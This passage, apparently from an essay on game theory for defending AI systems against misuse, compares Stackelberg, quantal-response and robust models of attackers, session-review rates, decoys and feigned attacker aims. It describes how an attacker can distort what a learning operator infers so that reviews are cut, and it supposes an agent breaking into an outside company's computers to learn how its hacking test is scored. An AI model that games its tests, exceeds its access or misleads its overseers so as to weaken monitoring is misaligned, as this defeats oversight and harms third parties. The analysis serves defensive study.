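The defender wants the attacker to strike target 2. If the defender guards the first group half the time, the first three targets each bring the attacker 0 on average and the fourth brings him −2. The strong equilibrium assumes that he then picks target 2, which gives the defender 50. But target 2 is never his only best choice. He prefers target 3, where he has most to gain, if the defender guards the group slightly less, and target 1, where he has least to lose, if the defender guards it slightly more. In both cases the defender gets about 0.

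The defender can do better by giving up on target 2. If it guards the first group just over 9/14 of the time, target 4 becomes the attacker's only best choice, and the defender gets about 8.8. Guo and colleagues call the best outcome a defender can bring about this way an inducible Stackelberg equilibrium, and prove that one always exists.

If the guard could protect any part of the group, as Korzhyk and colleagues require, the defender could lower the protection on target 2 alone and make it the attacker's preferred target. Separate filters for separate kinds of misuse probably meet this requirement, but safety training is more like the guard who must cover the whole group, because teaching a model to refuse one kind of request usually changes how it responds to similar ones.

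In simulations with random payoffs and three or five guards, Guo and colleagues found that the defender's payoff in the strong equilibrium was higher than the defender could secure in 18% to 38% of games, depending on the setting. In 4% to 14% of games, the defender would also have done better with a different strategy. Overestimating a defence was much more common than choosing the wrong one, but it can still do harm if it leads a defender to buy too little protection. Random payoffs may not resemble those of any real system, but a defender that knows what the attacker wants can check whether it can induce a particular attack by solving a single linear program.

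## Attackers who do not act as the rational model says

A defender who wants to steer an attacker has to know what he wants and trust him to pursue it competently. Real attackers can depart from this picture in four ways:

- An attacker may make mistakes often. Selten's trembles shrink to nothing, whereas a careless attacker may go on choosing badly one time in five.
- He may want something the defender hasn't thought of. Someone who attacks a chatbot to embarrass its maker isn't making a mistake when he ignores the threat of a ban, and he will ignore it next time too.
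- He may have false beliefs about the defence. He then chooses the best response to a defence that doesn't exist, and does so every time.
- He may search too little to find his best attack. Trembles leave the best attack by far the likeliest, but nobody can choose an attack he has never thought of.

Vanishing trembles cover none of these cases, so a defence can be trembling-hand perfect and still do badly in all four.

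### Quantal response

The standard model of frequent mistakes is quantal response, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey brought into game theory in 1995. A player chooses option a with probability

P(a) = e^(λU(a)) / Σ e^(λU(b)),

where U(a) is the expected payoff of a and the sum runs over all the player's options b. The parameter λ is the player's precision. At λ = 0 he picks at random, and as λ grows he comes closer to always giving his best response. At λ = 1 he chooses an option worth 1 more than another about 2.7 times as often, and one worth 5 more about 148 times as often, so costly mistakes are much rarer than cheap ones. The number means nothing without the scale of the payoffs. If an analyst doubles all of a player's payoffs, she has to halve λ to describe the same behaviour.

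In the inspection game, an attempt at misuse is worth 4 − 8q to the attacker when the operator reviews a share q of sessions, and staying out is worth 0. A quantal attacker therefore makes an attempt with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(λ(8q − 4))),

and the operator gets −q − 10(1 − q)P. If the operator reviews exactly half the sessions, both options are worth 0 to the attacker, so he attempts misuse half the time whatever his precision. The operator then gets −0.5 − 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = −3, instead of the −0.5 that the strong Stackelberg equilibrium predicts. Reviewing slightly more, which is enough to deter a perfectly rational attacker, hardly helps against an imprecise one.

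| Precision λ | Best review rate | Operator's payoff at that rate | Operator's payoff at 51% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | −1.00 | −2.91 |
| 1 | 87% | −0.93 | −2.86 |
| 2 | 74% | −0.79 | −2.76 |
| 5 | 63% | −0.65 | −2.48 |
| 10 | 57% | −0.59 | −2.03 |
| Perfect best response | Just over 50% | About −0.50 | −0.51 |

With a precision of 1 and the best review rate, the attacker still attempts misuse in about 5% of sessions, but fewer than 1% of sessions end in successful misuse. The operator gains only 0.07 compared with reviewing everything. The operator gains nothing by skipping any reviews if the precision is below about 0.55.

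Harsher punishment helps against an imprecise attacker because he loses more from each mistake and so makes fewer of them. If his loss when caught rises from 4 to 12, the best review rate at a precision of 1 drops from 87% to 53%, and the operator's loss falls from 0.93 to 0.58.

### Attackers whom nothing deters

Punishment does nothing to an attacker who doesn't mind being caught. Suppose that in a share t of sessions the attacker attempts misuse whatever the review rate, while the others are rational. An operator who reviews more than half the sessions deters the rational attackers and gets

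−q − 10t(1 − q).

If t is below 0.1, each extra review costs more than it saves, so the operator should review just over half the sessions and accept a loss of about 0.5 + 5t. If t is above 0.1, it should review every session and lose 1. The threshold is the cost of a review divided by the loss from a missed attempt, as it was for accidental attempts. Few attackers will attempt misuse by accident in a tenth of sessions, but a tenth of attackers could plausibly hold a grudge or a fanatical belief.

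People who can't be deterred may also do more harm than the rest. If each of their successes causes the operator a loss of 100 instead of 10, the operator should review everything once these people appear in more than 1% of sessions. Making attacks more expensive won't discourage them much, since they value success so highly.

The operator loses less if it can tell which sessions are likely to involve these attackers. Suppose they appear in 5% of sessions, and a quick screening test flags 10% of all sessions, including 80% of those with such attackers. If the operator reviews every flagged session and just over half of the others, it loses about 0.6 on average, compared with 0.75 if it treats all sessions alike.

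### Experiments with human attackers

In *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) tested how well security strategies work against people. A subject tried to steal a treasure from behind one of eight doors, which stood for the terminals of Los Angeles airport, while pirates guarded three of them. Every door had its own rewards and penalties in points for both sides, and each point was worth 15 cents to the subject. Before choosing, some subjects saw where the pirates had stood in five or twenty earlier rounds, some saw nothing, and some learned the exact probability that each door would be guarded. In all, 218 people played 2,960 games.

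The experiment included DOBSS, the program that had scheduled security at the real airport since 2007. It computes the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, so it assumes that attackers choose perfectly and break ties in the defender's favour. Its main rival, COBRA, assumes that an attacker may choose any door within 2.5 points of his best one, and it prepares for whichever of these would hurt the defender most. COBRA also assumes that people who have seen little of the defence expect the guards to be spread evenly. Its attacker acts on

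perceived probability = α × (even spread) + (1 − α) × (true probability),

where α is larger for people who have seen less.

In one of the four sets of payoffs, when subjects knew the exact probabilities, the defender averaged −0.33 with a version of COBRA and −2.19 with DOBSS. Pita and colleagues had expected that version to be at a disadvantage because it kept α above zero even though subjects knew the probabilities. People apparently don't make full use of the probabilities they are given. But in another set of payoffs, DOBSS did better than all the other methods when subjects knew the probabilities, by a statistically significant margin.

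Pita and colleagues chose three of the four sets so that small departures from the attacker's best choice could greatly reduce the defender's payoff. The experiment therefore shows that assuming perfect rationality can lead to large losses, but not how often it does. The fourth set was zero-sum, so an attacker who departed from his best choice could only help the defender. Preparing for near-best choices therefore gave exactly the same strategy as DOBSS in that set.

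Later researchers disagreed about whether to model people's mistakes or just limit the damage. *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Pita, John and colleagues, 2012), written by COBRA's developers, notes that COBRA gives no protection against a choice just outside its margin, and that a defence based on quantal response depends heavily on a good estimate of λ. It proposes an alternative, MATCH, which assumes the attacker will make his best choice but limits how much any other choice can hurt the defender. If the attacker gives up 2 points by choosing something else, the defender may lose at most β × 2, where β is a number the defender sets. The researchers tested MATCH with 253 people recruited online, who played 5,956 games.

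*Modeling human adversary decision making in security games* (Nguyen, Pita and colleagues, 2013) reported that MATCH significantly outperformed the leading quantal-response method, even when researchers had plenty of data on people's choices. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2013) reported that a refined quantal model, SU-BRQR, could overtake MATCH given enough data. The second study also tested security intelligence experts, who played more rationally than the online workers. Against the experts, SU-BRQR still did better than a strategy that assumed perfect rationality, but its lead over MATCH was smaller than against the online workers. The results for experts are the most relevant to AI companies, whose serious attackers are likely to be practised, although experts playing for points may behave differently from criminals.

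Security agencies have used both kinds of model. PROTECT, which helps protect US ports, was the first system to use quantal response in the field. Attacks on ports and airports are too rare for these deployments to provide much evidence about which model describes attackers better.

### Decoys for an imprecise attacker

Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) apply quantal response to computer networks in *Beyond Best Response*. In their model, a defender places a decoy at random on one machine in a network, and an attacker who knows the probabilities picks a machine to attack. They simulated networks of 8 and 16 machines with real, published vulnerabilities, scored in two ways, which gave four games. In each game they compared the strong Stackelberg strategy with strategies designed for quantal attackers, for each pairing of six assumed and six true values of λ. The quantal strategies did better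 in all 144 comparisons, including those where the assumed λ was wrong by a factor of 100.

The improvement comes from ties between the attacker's options. In the main game, the Stackelberg strategy leaves five machines equally attractive to him: three copies of one server and two gateways. The defender gets −76.92 if he attacks a server, as the Stackelberg solution assumes, and about −78.2 if he attacks a gateway. A quantal attacker chooses each of the five equally often, so the defender's average is about −77.4. The quantal strategies protect nearly the same machines but with slightly different probabilities, which makes the defender's payoff depend less on how the attacker breaks the tie. In another game, the defender's payoffs from the tied machines differed much more, and the Stackelberg strategy gave the defender about −80 instead of the predicted −63.1.

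Rahman and colleagues also tried one quantal strategy against 18 attackers who follow different rules. It beat the Stackelberg strategy against 12 of them, roughly tied against two, and lost against four by 0.12 to 0.24. Those four reliably pick the single best target, except when they choose entirely at random.

The study is a convincing test of what happens when attackers don't break ties as the defender hopes, but it doesn't show what happens when they often choose badly. A successful attack in this game can be worth around 100 points, whereas payoffs in the experiment with the doors ran from −10 to 10. At a precision (λ) of 2, an attacker is about 22,000 times as likely to choose a target as one worth 5 points less, so he hardly ever errs except between targets of nearly equal value. Indeed, the Stackelberg strategy's result changes by only 0.04 as λ goes from 0.5 to 50.

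Rahman and colleagues also claim gains of 46% to 175% in their abstract, but the gains in the main game are 0.03 to 0.49 points, or less than 1%. The larger percentages come from other versions of the game, and percentages of a payoff have no fixed meaning because payoffs have no natural zero. The researchers call the absolute margins modest and stress their consistency.

Computing such a strategy took under a second for 16 machines. Games with several moves in sequence, such as a conversation with a chatbot, are much harder. *Computing Quantal Stackelberg Equilibrium in Extensive-Form Games*, by Černý, Lisý and colleagues, reports that the methods for one-shot games don't carry over to sequential ones. It also proves that the problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an exact method that stays fast as the game grows.

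### Attackers who miss their best option

An attacker can reason perfectly and still be unable to use his best attack. *Refinement of Strong Stackelberg Equilibria in Security Games* (An, Tambe and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of an attacker who can't get a ticket for the flight he most wants to target. He then turns to his next-best option, which the defender may have neglected because it did not expect him to choose it.

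In one of their games, two guards protect three targets. The attacker prefers target 3 even when it is fully guarded, and the defender gets 6 if he strikes it. One guard therefore always covers target 3, while the other can divide its time between targets 1 and 2 in different ways. It can guard target 1 all the time, or guard target 1 75% of the time and target 2 the rest. Both are equilibrium strategies worth 6 to the defender. But if target 3 is unavailable, the attacker responds to the first strategy by striking the unguarded target 2, and the defender gets 2. Under the second strategy, the attacker is indifferent between targets 1 and 2, and the defender gets 3.75 if he chooses target 1. The defender can guarantee nearly 3.75 by moving slightly more protection to target 2, so that the attacker prefers target 1.

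An and colleagues borrow Selten's idea of a small probability that something goes wrong. In their model, a target may become unavailable, and the attacker then makes the best choice among those that remain. The defender first finds the strategies that maximise its payoff against an unrestricted attacker, then picks among them to prepare for the attacker's second choice, then the third. This protection doesn't reduce the defender's payoff against an unrestricted attacker, so there is little reason not to use it. It can't help when only one strategy achieves the maximum, or when so many attackers lack their best option that the defender should prepare for them first.

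In the two-route game, such attackers change the defender's best strategy only if they are common. Suppose that a share m of attackers know only the less valuable route, worth 1, and that the rest know both routes and the probability with which the defender guards each. The defender should still guard the more valuable route three quarters of the time unless m is above 3/4. If m is 90%, the defender should always guard the less valuable route, which reduces its expected loss from 0.75 to 0.3. But relying on attackers' limited search is dangerous when they share what they find, because the defender's loss rises to 3 if the ignorant attackers learn about the other route.

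### Misleading the attacker

Defenders can also try to mislead attackers. Wu and colleagues suggest that a defender in the game about disguised requests could pretend to fall for certain disguises and return harmless, uninformative answers. The attacker would conclude that these disguises work and keep using them, and the defender could concentrate its effort on them.

With a budget of c, the defender can now fully cover one false weak point for each of c intents. It covers the likeliest intents first, so the attacker's value becomes

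1 − (the total probability of the c likeliest intents).

In the example with 20 disguises, five equally likely intents and a budget of 10, the attacker's value drops from 0.9 to 0, and only half the budget is needed. With a budget of 3, it drops from 0.97 to 0.4. The attacker's value no longer depends on the number of disguises, so inventing more doesn't help an attacker who keeps choosing the false weak points.

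All of this depends on the attacker believing the signals. Suppose the defender puts five units on the false weak points and spreads the other five over the remaining 19 disguises for one intent. An attacker who isn't fooled succeeds about 95% of the time, compared with 90% against the ordinary defence. The deception still lowers the average success rate if it fools more than about 5% of attackers. This threshold is low mainly because the ordinary defence in this example is so poor.

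Attackers may not stay fooled for long, because someone who wants working instructions will find out that an answer is useless when he tries to use it, and he can warn others. An automated attacker that relies only on another program to judge whether it has succeeded may take longer to detect the deception. Innocent users could also receive false answers if their questions resemble disguised requests, and Wu and colleagues' formula doesn't include this harm.

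*Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) describes a way to mislead an attacker who learns from real results. The attacker uses a learning algorithm that favours options that might still turn out to be the best. The defender first makes one option genuinely rewarding, then changes its strategy so that this option is no longer the best, while the algorithm's estimate of it is still high. The paper doesn't claim that this benefits the defender in every game. To use this method, an AI company would have to let some attacks succeed, which makes sense only for attacks that do little harm.

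### Attackers who feign other aims

Attackers can mislead a defender that learns from their behaviour. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) considers a defender with one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from A or 1 from B, and nothing if the target is guarded. These are the attacker's payoffs from the two-route game, and a defender that knows them again guards A three quarters of the time. The attacker strikes A and gains 3/4 on average, while the defender loses 1/4.

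Now suppose the defender has to infer the attacker's aims from his choices, and the attacker behaves as though A were also worth only 1 to him. The defender learns to guard each target half the time. The attacker then strikes A and gets 3/2, twice as much as before, and the defender's loss doubles to 1/2. The defender can't detect the deception because the attacker behaves just as someone who valued the targets equally would.

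Gan and colleagues prove that in security games of this kind, an optimal strategy for the attacker is always to mislead the defender into playing a maximin strategy, which is best against the worst possible attacker. The defender could have computed that strategy without observing any attacker, so it gains nothing from learning.

The defender can respond by committing in advance to how it will use what it learns. In the example, if the attacker seems to value the targets equally, the defender could guard A 50% of the time and B 49%. An attacker who did value them equally would strike B, so the impostor must do the same to maintain the pretence. He then gets 0.51, less than the 0.75 he would have got by acting honestly. Gan and colleagues compute the best policy of this kind and propose a simpler rule, inspired by quantal response, in which the defender deliberately acts somewhat irrationally.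 Both significantly improved the defender's payoff in randomly generated games. Neither can do better than maximin against an attacker whose true interests are the opposite of the defender's.

Their attacker never drops the pretence, because doing so would reveal the deception, but in the inspection game he would have to drop it to gain anything. Suppose he pretends that a success is worth only 1 to him, so that the operator thinks reviewing just over 20% of sessions is enough to deter him. Someone with those payoffs would not attack, so he gains nothing while he keeps up the pretence. Once the operator has cut its reviews, however, he can start attacking and get about 2.4 per session until the operator notices. A long period without attacks is therefore poor evidence that a low review rate is safe.

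Rahman and colleagues suggest fitting the precision λ to attackers' observed choices where such data exist, but a patient attacker could use the same trick to distort the estimate, choosing badly on purpose while the defender collects the data.

### AI agents as attackers

An AI agent doesn't get tired and can try thousands of attacks that a person would never get round to. Its ability to search is probably closer to the rational model than a person's is, but its aims are harder to predict.

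*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 invented scenarios, each with the structure of a simple two-player game. In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same decision. In the prisoner's dilemmas, where a player always does better by defecting, Grok 4.1 Fast cooperated 2% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98%, and the other models were spread between them.

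Mistakes alone don't explain these differences. A quantal player would defect at least half the time in these games, whatever its precision λ. Seven of the 15 models cooperated more than half the time, so no value of λ can describe them if their own payoffs are the ones stated in the scenario. It seems more likely that they gave weight to the other side's welfare. In the games without a conflict of interest, every model chose the best joint outcome at least 96% of the time, which suggests that they generally understood what was good for both players.

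Cobben and colleagues studied choices in single rounds, and none of the models was trying to break into anything. The same model might also behave very differently if an attacker had removed its safety training or told it to win at all costs. The developers have since released newer models. The results still show that a defender who knows only that an attacker is a language model can predict little about its choices, and would also have to know which model it is and what instructions it has.

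When a person uses an agent as a tool, the person supplies the aim, and the agent may simply pursue it more competently than the person could. An agent can also pursue an aim that nobody intended. Suppose an agent being tested on its hacking skills breaks into an outside company's computers to find out how the test is scored. The company is unlikely to have included that aim in a payoff table, and it is not obvious that the threat of a ban or a lawsuit would deter the agent.

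Theorists have begun to adapt Stackelberg games to such players. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025) proposes an equilibrium in which each language model acts on its own, possibly mistaken, prediction of how the other will respond, and illustrates it with deceptive emails. Applying this equilibrium still requires measuring what each model believes about the other.

Agents also differ from people in how often they make the same mistake together. If 1,000 people each independently have a 5% chance of making a mistake, about 50 will make it. A thousand copies of one agent with the same instructions may nearly all make it or nearly all avoid it. The average number of mistakes is the same, but a defender may have to deal with hundreds of harmful ones at once.

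### Planning for the worst case

If attackers are this hard to predict, a defender might prefer not to model them and to choose the strategy with the best worst case. In the inspection game, that strategy is to review every session, which gives the defender a payoff of −1 whatever the attacker does.

MATCH offers a compromise by limiting the operator's loss, when the attacker departs from his best choice, to β times the attacker's own loss. If the operator reviews a share q of sessions greater than half, the attacker's best choice is to stay out. If he attacks anyway, he loses 8q − 4 on average and the operator loses 10(1 − q). The operator therefore has to review at least 78% of sessions with β = 1 and at least 86% with β = 0.5. The second figure is almost the same as the best rate against a quantal attacker with a precision of 1. The table compares the operator's payoffs.

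| Review rate | Rational attacker | Attacker with precision 1 | Attacker who always attempts misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 50%, best against a rational attacker | −0.5 | −3 | −5.5 |
| 78%, MATCH with β = 1 | −0.78 | −1.00 | −3.00 |
| 87%, best against precision 1 | −0.87 | −0.93 | −2.17 |
| 100%, best worst case | −1 | −1 | −1 |

These payoffs make a strong case for worst-case planning. An operator that reviews everything loses at most 0.5 more than it would with the best strategy for a known attacker, while one that relies on the attacker's rationality can lose 4.5 more than it would by reviewing everything. The attacker also can't undermine the worst-case guarantee by feigning his aims, because the operator learns nothing from him that he could falsify.

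In other cases, planning for the worst case can increase the defender's losses much more. In Gan and colleagues' example, the maximin strategy doubles the defender's loss against an honest attacker. For a classifier, the worst case is that an attacker has altered every picture, and the defender should then use the hardened network. But if the attacker has altered only 1% of the pictures, hardening can cause many more mistakes than it prevents, as in the earlier example based on Samsinger and colleagues' figures. If a company judges the worst case for a language model only by harmful replies, it will choose a model that refuses everything. Once it also cares about ordinary users, how much usefulness it should give up depends on how many attackers there are and what they want.

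An operator that plans for the worst case must still specify what attackers can do. The guarantee of −1 holds only if reviews never fail and no missed attempt does more harm than the operator expects, and the operator's worst case doesn't include attacks it hasn't imagined. The guarantee also requires enough reviewers to cover every session. If the operator can review only 60% of sessions and chooses them at random, its worst case is −4.6. It can improve on that only by targeting its reviews, which requires some idea of who is likely to attack.
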